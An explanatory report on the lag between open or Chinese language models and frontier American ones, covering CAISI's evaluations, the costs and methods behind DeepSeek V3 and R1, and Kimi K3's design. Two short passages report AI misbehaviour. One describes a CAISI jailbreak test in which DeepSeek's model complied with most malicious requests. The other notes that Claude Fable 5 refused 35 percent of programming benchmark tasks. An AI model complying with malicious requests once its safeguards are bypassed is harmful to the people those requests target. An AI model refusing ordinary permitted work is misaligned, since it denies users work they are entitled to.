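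Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a similar figure in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it used METR's measurements of *time horizons* to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The underlying data may also be thin. A reader of *How far behind are open models* pointed out in 2026 that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for Kimi K2 in November 2025. Kimi K2's time horizon roughly matched that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then more than eight months old.

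### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with two-month-old American models, but in CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

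CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ converts the difference into a probability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then puts ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

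GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
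| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the first six tests, V4 is on average 4 points behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. On the last three, it is 35 points behind GPT-5.5 and 16 behind Opus. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, so those three tests make up half the total weight. Without them, the lag would be much shorter.

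Two of the three, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use tasks that CAISI describes as held out, meaning developers shouldn't have been able to train on them. This makes the two benchmarks better evidence of general ability, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI wrote PortBench and hadn't yet published a full description. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are only semi-private, meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. *How far behind are open models* warns that such exposure would tend to help closed models, because testing a closed model requires sending the tasks to its owner.

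CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which addresses the suspicion that it selected tests that showed large gaps. The gaps are also not larger on some tests only because the others were too easy. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on FrontierScience, a published test, as on PortBench, but V4 trailed it by 5 points on FrontierScience and 34 on PortBench. Part of that difference may be due to subject, since FrontierScience covers science and PortBench covers rewriting software in a different programming language.

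CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of American models. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper in five of seven tests, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

The choice of models in the cost comparison makes V4's price advantage look small. GPT-5.5 matched or beat V4 on every test, so it can only have been excluded because of its price, even though a customer might well be choosing between the two. The cost comparison also omits PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, for technical reasons. Still, it shows that leading developers as well as followers benefit when a given ability gets cheaper. OpenAI's small model was nearly as capable as DeepSeek's flagship (749 points to 800) and cost a similar amount to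 use.

### Why the estimates disagree

Tuning models to popular tests, which Shah blamed for inflated catch-up rates, can also make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them private, to estimate the effect. For each test, it sets target scores, usually 5 points apart, and records the time between the first closed model reaching each target and the first open model doing so. The current lag is roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. On both, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

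The private figure may be too high. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests. But according to the analysis, the lag in real work could be even longer, because leading companies have more customers to learn from and may care less about test scores.

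A developer can be close to the frontier in one skill and far from it in another. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 second only to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the same model scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

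The average lag depends on how much weight each skill gets. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. Tests of software agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis' index, and followers have gained most in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post covering 18 measures, finds that the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags rose moderately. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

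The choice of tests also has to change over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each test suits models from a particular period, so no fixed set should be used to judge all past models. Old tests become too easy to distinguish between good models, and new ones may be too hard to show any progress among older models.

Evaluators also run the models differently. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, and longer reasoning usually raises the score and the cost. CAISI used the highest settings but limited the number of tokens in its agent tests, which can lower the score of a model that needs more steps. On ARC-AGI-2, it measured 63 percent for Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5, while the test's creators reported about 69 and 85 percent, partly because the two combine results differently. Without a tight token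 limit, a follower can make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the office test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

Finally, these estimates leave out models that leading companies use internally but haven't released, so Epoch AI expects its own figure to understate the true gap. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, until 9 June. If the February version was already as good, the public frontier was three and a half months behind Anthropic's own. Followers have unreleased models too, so the estimates understate the gap only by the difference between the leaders' release delay and the followers'.

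### Readings from late 2026

Most of the lags in Raschka's series, which covers releases from May 2024 to December 2026, fall between two and six months, with no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December, despite Amazon's wealth.

These figures come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The company's Intelligence Index keeps changing its tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 on it in July and 44 in October, according to the German news item *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026).

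The gap in points can swing widely within a few weeks. She Zongming's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major models around that time. Artificial Analysis then calculated that publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that the new model even passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But by 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its own score had fallen from 55 to about 46, so at least part of the change probably came from new tests or settings.

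Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at a record low of 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, because scores also converge as models approach a test's maximum.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and efforts to stop distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next major model, expected in November, might not appear until 2027. If nobody releases a better open model first, Kimi K3.1 Pro will be six months behind by early March.

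### Compared with a tenfold gap in compute

In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods was 11 months behind. Most of the measured lags are shorter. Assuming the same growth rates, the table shows how large a compute gap would produce each lag, and how much compute the follower would need to save relative to the leader if the real gap were tenfold.

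| Measured lag | Compute gap that would produce it | Saving needed with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | 1.9x | 5.3x |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, open weights) | 2.3x | 4.4x |
| 7 months (Epoch AI, China) | 4.3x | 2.3x |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 5.2x | 1.9x |

A single pair of models gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the second figure speculative. A 16-fold gap in training compute should have put Kimi K2 Thinking 13 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, it was 6.7 months behind when it came out in November 2025, about the lag expected from a fourfold gap.

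Savings of two to five times are about what Epoch AI tentatively expects from distillation, so distillation could explain the whole difference. Another possible explanation is that efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year. At tenfold, the predicted lag is only seven months. Public tests may also make followers look better than they are. On private tests the lag is eight to ten months, which is close to the predicted 11 and leaves little to explain.

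The comparison also favours followers because it treats them as a group. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each had the best Chinese model at different times, and Epoch AI always counts whichever is ahead, so any one of them has usually been further behind than the average gap suggests. The leading side is also a group, but of fewer companies with much larger budgets.

Despite these problems, followers have stayed some months behind for three years while their models improved enormously. The lag formula predicts this pattern when leaders and followers add compute at a similar pace, and the pattern supports Amodei's claim that leaders stay ahead. If efficiency alone were enough to reach the frontier, some cheaper developer should have taken the lead by now. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American. In December 2026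 the best closed model still led on Raschka's measure, by 368 points to 337.

The same lag suggests that a lead in compute doesn't protect any particular ability for long. About two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that scored just as high. A leading developer that stopped improving its models would probably lose its advantage within a year, even to competitors with much less compute. Leading developers have to keep paying for new models to stay a few months ahead.

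## DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-known case of a cheap model near the frontier comes from DeepSeek, a spinoff of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer used AI for trading and bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted chip exports. High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors showed little interest. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees.

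DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of the company's paper on R1. All are percentages except the Codeforces score, which is the model's percentile among human competitors.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
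| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.3 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 65.0 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 28.4 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 16.0 | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 20.3 | 23.6 | 58.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 50.8 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 45.3 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

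V3 beat GPT-4o on everything here except obscure facts, and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tests but lost on others. R1 was close to o1 on most tests. DeepSeek chose the tests, and it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for writing style. R1 was therefore level with the best models people could use, but OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger model it had not yet released.

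A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, wiping out $600 billion in market value, a one-day record according to TechSpot. Investors worried that if a start-up could build such a model without spending a fortune on chips, others could too. Amodei called the fall baffling, since he considered V3 the real innovation and it had been out for a month. He suspected R1 got so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

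R1's price also made it look cheap to train. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's large profit margin, so the prices are weak evidence of what either model cost to train.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for V3 and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The R1 paper does the same for the later stages.

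| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The famous $5.576 million figure is the sum of the three V3 rows. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the range Denain and Wu consider plausible, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

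Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had underreported the cost, as some people suspected, when it checked the figures against the model's size and the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak speed, so if anything the run was expensive for a model of this design. Amodei also accepted the reported cost, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of training text.

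DeepSeek published the cost of R1 only in September 2025, alongside the *Nature* version of the paper (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that covers only the stages after V3. It was still lower than the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had guessed. The two main R1 runs used 512 chips for a total of less than 12 days, although Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld the cost because outsiders could infer from it how many chips the company really had.

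### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek says in the V3 report that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. One of V3's main techniques, a compressed form of attention memory, took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. For R1, DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips that don't appear in the table. V3's later training also used answers from an early, unreleased R1 model, and 5,000 chip-hours is almost certainly too little to include the computing time needed to make that model.

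The figure excludes salaries too. DeepSeek has reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

The largest omission is the hardware. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. Many of the others were H20s, which are less suited to training, and some of those were still on order. They estimate that the servers cost $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Amodei repeats the 50,000 estimate but says he can't be certain of it.

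If the estimate is right, the 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could have supplied all of V3's chip-hours in six days. That would have left a lot of capacity for experiments, although DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much it used. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent $3.40 to $9.40 on other research compute for each dollar they spent on final runs. At those ratios, V3's total research compute, including the final run, would come to between $25 million and $58 million.

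Amodei goes further and says that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. This seems exaggerated. If $1.6 billion of servers lose 28 percent of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use, they cost about $450 million a year before electricity and other running costs. That is far more than the $5.6 million figure suggested, but only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

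### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its main layers contains 257 small sub-networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and the eight of the other 256 that best suit a token also process it, so each token uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters.

This design is hard to train because the model can keep picking the same few experts, so the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's selection score. After each training step, it lowered the adjustment for overused experts and raised it for underused ones. In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, this method scored better than the penalty on most benchmarks.

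The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent from chip to chip. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, a simple setup could have spent longer on this traffic than the 55 days the whole pretraining run took. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could compute while data was in transit. The H800's slow connections made these measures especially important.

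Compressed attention memory saves money mainly when people use the model. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token to refer back to. V3 stores a short summary of that information and reconstructs the details as needed. Patel and colleagues say this cuts the required memory by about 93 percent compared with the standard method. DeepSeek introduced the technique in V2, its previous model, in the first half of 2024.

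DeepSeek sped up V3's training by storing most of the numbers in the model's largest calculations in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of those calculations. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers saves money without reducing the number of operations, so the savings don't show up in training compute measured in FLOP. Patel and colleagues say leading American companies had also been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

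### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei argues that V3's cost was about what the existing trend predicted. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4x a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judges V3 to be about 2x behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that a model at V3's level would have needed half of Sonnet's compute even with the same methods. With both factors, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still have been on trend.

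Amodei says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost only 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, which is why he calls V3 "on-trend at best".

His dates don't quite support the eightfold figure. He says DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024 and that it came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Costs that fall fourfold a year fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, not 3 to 4. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result. If Sonnet cost more than the amount in the last column, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted.

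| Assumptions | Expected cost ratio | Cost of Sonnet that would put V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's: 4x a year, one year, V3 weaker by 2x | 8x | $45 million |
| 4x a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 weaker by 2x | 4.5x to 6.3x | $25–35 million |
| 4x a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 as good as Sonnet | 2.2x to 3.2x | $13–18 million |
| 3x a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 weaker by 2x | 3.8x to 5.0x | $21–28 million |
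| 10x a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 weaker by 2x | 7.7x to 13.6x | $43–76 million |

The 2x adjustment for V3's weakness matters a lot, but it is only a judgement. Amodei calls it generous to DeepSeek because he thinks Sonnet was far better at real programming. The test scores are mixed: Sonnet led by 9 points on software repairs and 6 on science, while V3 led by 23 on competition mathematics. Some of V3's lead in mathematics probably came from the answers by R1, a reasoning model, in its later training, and OpenAI had just shown that such models were worth building. On the other hand, DeepSeek compared V3 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which was only two months old.

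Amodei doesn't say whether his figure for Sonnet uses rental prices, as DeepSeek's does, or the cost of hardware that Anthropic or its partners own. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give estimates about twice as high, so the accounting method could affect the comparison as much as V3's supposed weakness.

Amodei also points out that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. That suggests steep cost reductions were normal, but prices include profit margins and are only indirect evidence of training costs.

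If Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million and the trend is 4x a year, V3 cost between a third of and almost twice what the trend predicted. Amodei's calculation therefore can't rule out that DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend. It does refute the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. That claim compares the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies.

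### Why R1 came so close to o1

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was fairly simple. To make R1-Zero, it gave the pretrained V3 questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program then checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. The training method compares every answer with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

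Here *r* is an answer's reward, and *A* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer has a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Unlike the more common method at the time, DeepSeek's method doesn't need a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is.

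If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so R1 depended on a strong starting model. The pretrained V3 already solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems, and R1-Zero reached 77.9 percent after 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore built R1 by starting again from V3, training it on several thousand readable examples, applying reinforcement learning, and adding examples on other subjects.

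All the work listed after V3 cost $294,000, or 5 percent of the combined total. In January, months before DeepSeek published that figure, Amodei had written that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The figure also falls between the $100,000 and $1 million he gave as examples of spending at the crossover point. OpenAI had far more money but had only just begun to spend it on this kind of training.

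Another possible explanation is that R1 learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it didn't add them on purpose. Patel and colleagues think some of the data did come from OpenAI. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, says he can't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's outputs. But he says other groups' attempts to replicate the method suggest that it works well enough without them.

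### How long the opening lasted

Amodei expected the crossover period to end soon. Patel and colleagues likewise expected followers to take longer to match new models once leaders learned to scale up the new method.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, by then V3.1, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

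DeepSeek had foreseen part of this problem. Its researchers wrote in the R1 paper that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on software repairs but 41 points higher on AIME. The gains that took little computation were in subjects where a program can mark an answer almost instantly. Longer tasks need more computation for every attempt, which favours companies with more chips. American companies also had strong commercial reasons to improve at programming, so compute may not explain the whole gap.

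CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Within eight months of the panic over R1, a leading company was selling a comparable model for less than DeepSeek's. The comparison excludes training costs, and DeepSeek's V4 later did better in a similar one.

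The evaluation had a political purpose, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, its results are consistent with the independent finding that open models lagged least around R1's release and fell further behind afterwards. CAISI also found a weakness that ability tests miss. When it used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A developer that matches a leading model's test scores may therefore not have paid for all the work that went into the leading model.

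Amodei correctly predicted that R1's near-parity wouldn't last. If he also meant that only the richest companies would soon be able to make good reasoning models, he was wrong. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released them since, and R1's published outputs made it easier to train small ones. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the frontier, well short of the years that a widening gap might suggest.

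### The case that DeepSeek made the frontier cheaper

The strongest comparison for DeepSeek is with Meta. Josephson notes that Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. In DeepSeek's tests, the pretrained version of V3 beat Llama's on most benchmarks. Meta had released its model only five months earlier, and a 4x yearly trend would reduce the chip-hours needed by less than half in that time. V3 therefore used about one-sixth of the chip-hours that the trend would predict from Llama. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says the numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs".

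DeepSeek then published its methods and the weights of both models, so other developers could use the results without repeating the research. For a short time in January 2025, a model whose final training runs cost about $6 million shared first place on a public ranking with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Counting only the cost of those runs, and comparing only released models, DeepSeek reached the frontier cheaply.

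However, few others could have done the same. DeepSeek needed a skilled team, thousands of chips for experiments, and a new training method that OpenAI had already shown to work. After the leading labs scaled up that method, DeepSeek fell behind again, and by 2026 it was raising billions of dollars. Meta's Llama is also an easy model to beat on efficiency, because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

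DeepSeek's innovations were also useful to richer companies. Josephson argues that the most important ones work best at large scale, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy any published improvement almost immediately. Amodei predicted that American and Chinese companies would apply whatever was new to them to training runs costing billions.

Leading companies may not have needed much help from DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025, by comparing V3 with their models, that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in efficiency. A month before R1 came out, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that cost less to use than R1. It beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported, according to Patel and colleagues, but it didn't cause a stock market panic. Google hadn't published its training cost.

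## Moonshot AI from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

A year and a half after R1, another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, came about as close to the frontier with a much bigger model. Moonshot, whose largest investors include Alibaba, had released Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took.

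In November 2025 Moonshot followed K2 with a reasoning model, K2 Thinking. Press reports put its training cost at $4.6 million, a figure that Moonshot's chief executive called unofficial. That figure is on the low side even for a final run. Using Denain and Wu's ranges for chip speed and rent, pretraining K2 alone would cost $3.6 million to $17 million, and the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for K2 Thinking would cost $5 million to $24 million. So the reported figure leaves little or no money for research.

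CAISI tested K2 Thinking against GPT-5, which was three months older. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5 | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
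| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 24 points on average in cybersecurity and by fewer than 4 on the other six tests. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and few people thought it was a new frontier model.

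### The claim that China had caught up

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights about ten days later. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at launch. It scored 57, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on rankings from Arena, where R1 had once shared first place. K3 ranked above both American models in web page design and above Claude Opus 4.8 in general text. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports his view that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of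 a six-to-eight-month gap, and puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

Moonshot claimed less. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), it conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably worse to use. These scores come from Moonshot's model card:

| Test | Subject | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
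| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt | Research physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Moonshot discloses that this happened on 35 percent of the tasks.

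scaling01 counted the results in the launch post. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, long texts or advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### Cheaper attention and more experts

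Some of K3's improvement came from better methods. A language model uses *attention* to draw on earlier parts of a text. For each token, a standard attention layer stores a key, which is used to judge the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds its content. The layer compares each new token's query with every stored key, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

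K3 replaces three of every four such layers with Kimi Delta Attention. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the idea starting from its simplest version, in which every token adds the product of its key *k* and value *v* to a single table, *S*:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

The layer reads the table by multiplying it by the query, *q*ₜᵀ*S*ₜ. Since the table always has 128 rows and 128 columns, the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth.

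A table that small can't keep a long text intact, and entries with similar keys get mixed up. To reduce this, Moonshot's version lets each of the 128 rows fade at its own rate, and it removes some of what the table already returns for a key before writing a new value there. The table still can't reliably return an exact word from far back in the text, so the remaining layers keep full attention with DeepSeek's compressed memory.

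Codepointer calculated that this mixture needs up to 3.9 times less memory than using DeepSeek's method in every layer, but slightly more for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculated from the published configuration that the part of K3's memory that grows with text length takes about 25 gigabytes for a million tokens, roughly a thirteenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would need.

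K3 also has more experts, with each layer picking 16 of 896 for each token, where K2 picked 8 of 384. The experts work on vectors half as wide, which makes the larger pool practical. DeepSeek-V3 used fixed-size adjustments to spread tokens evenly across experts, but with almost 900 experts these tend to overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead calculates the size of each adjustment from the routing scores, an improvement it could make because DeepSeek had published the original method.

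The share of experts in use fell only slightly, from 2.1 percent in K2 to 1.8 percent in K3. The share of all parameters in use rose from 3.1 to 3.7 percent, so K3 isn't sparser overall.

K3 also changes how layers use earlier results. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its result to a running total, which dilutes the early results. K3 groups its 93 layers into blocks, and every layer can retrieve what earlier blocks produced.

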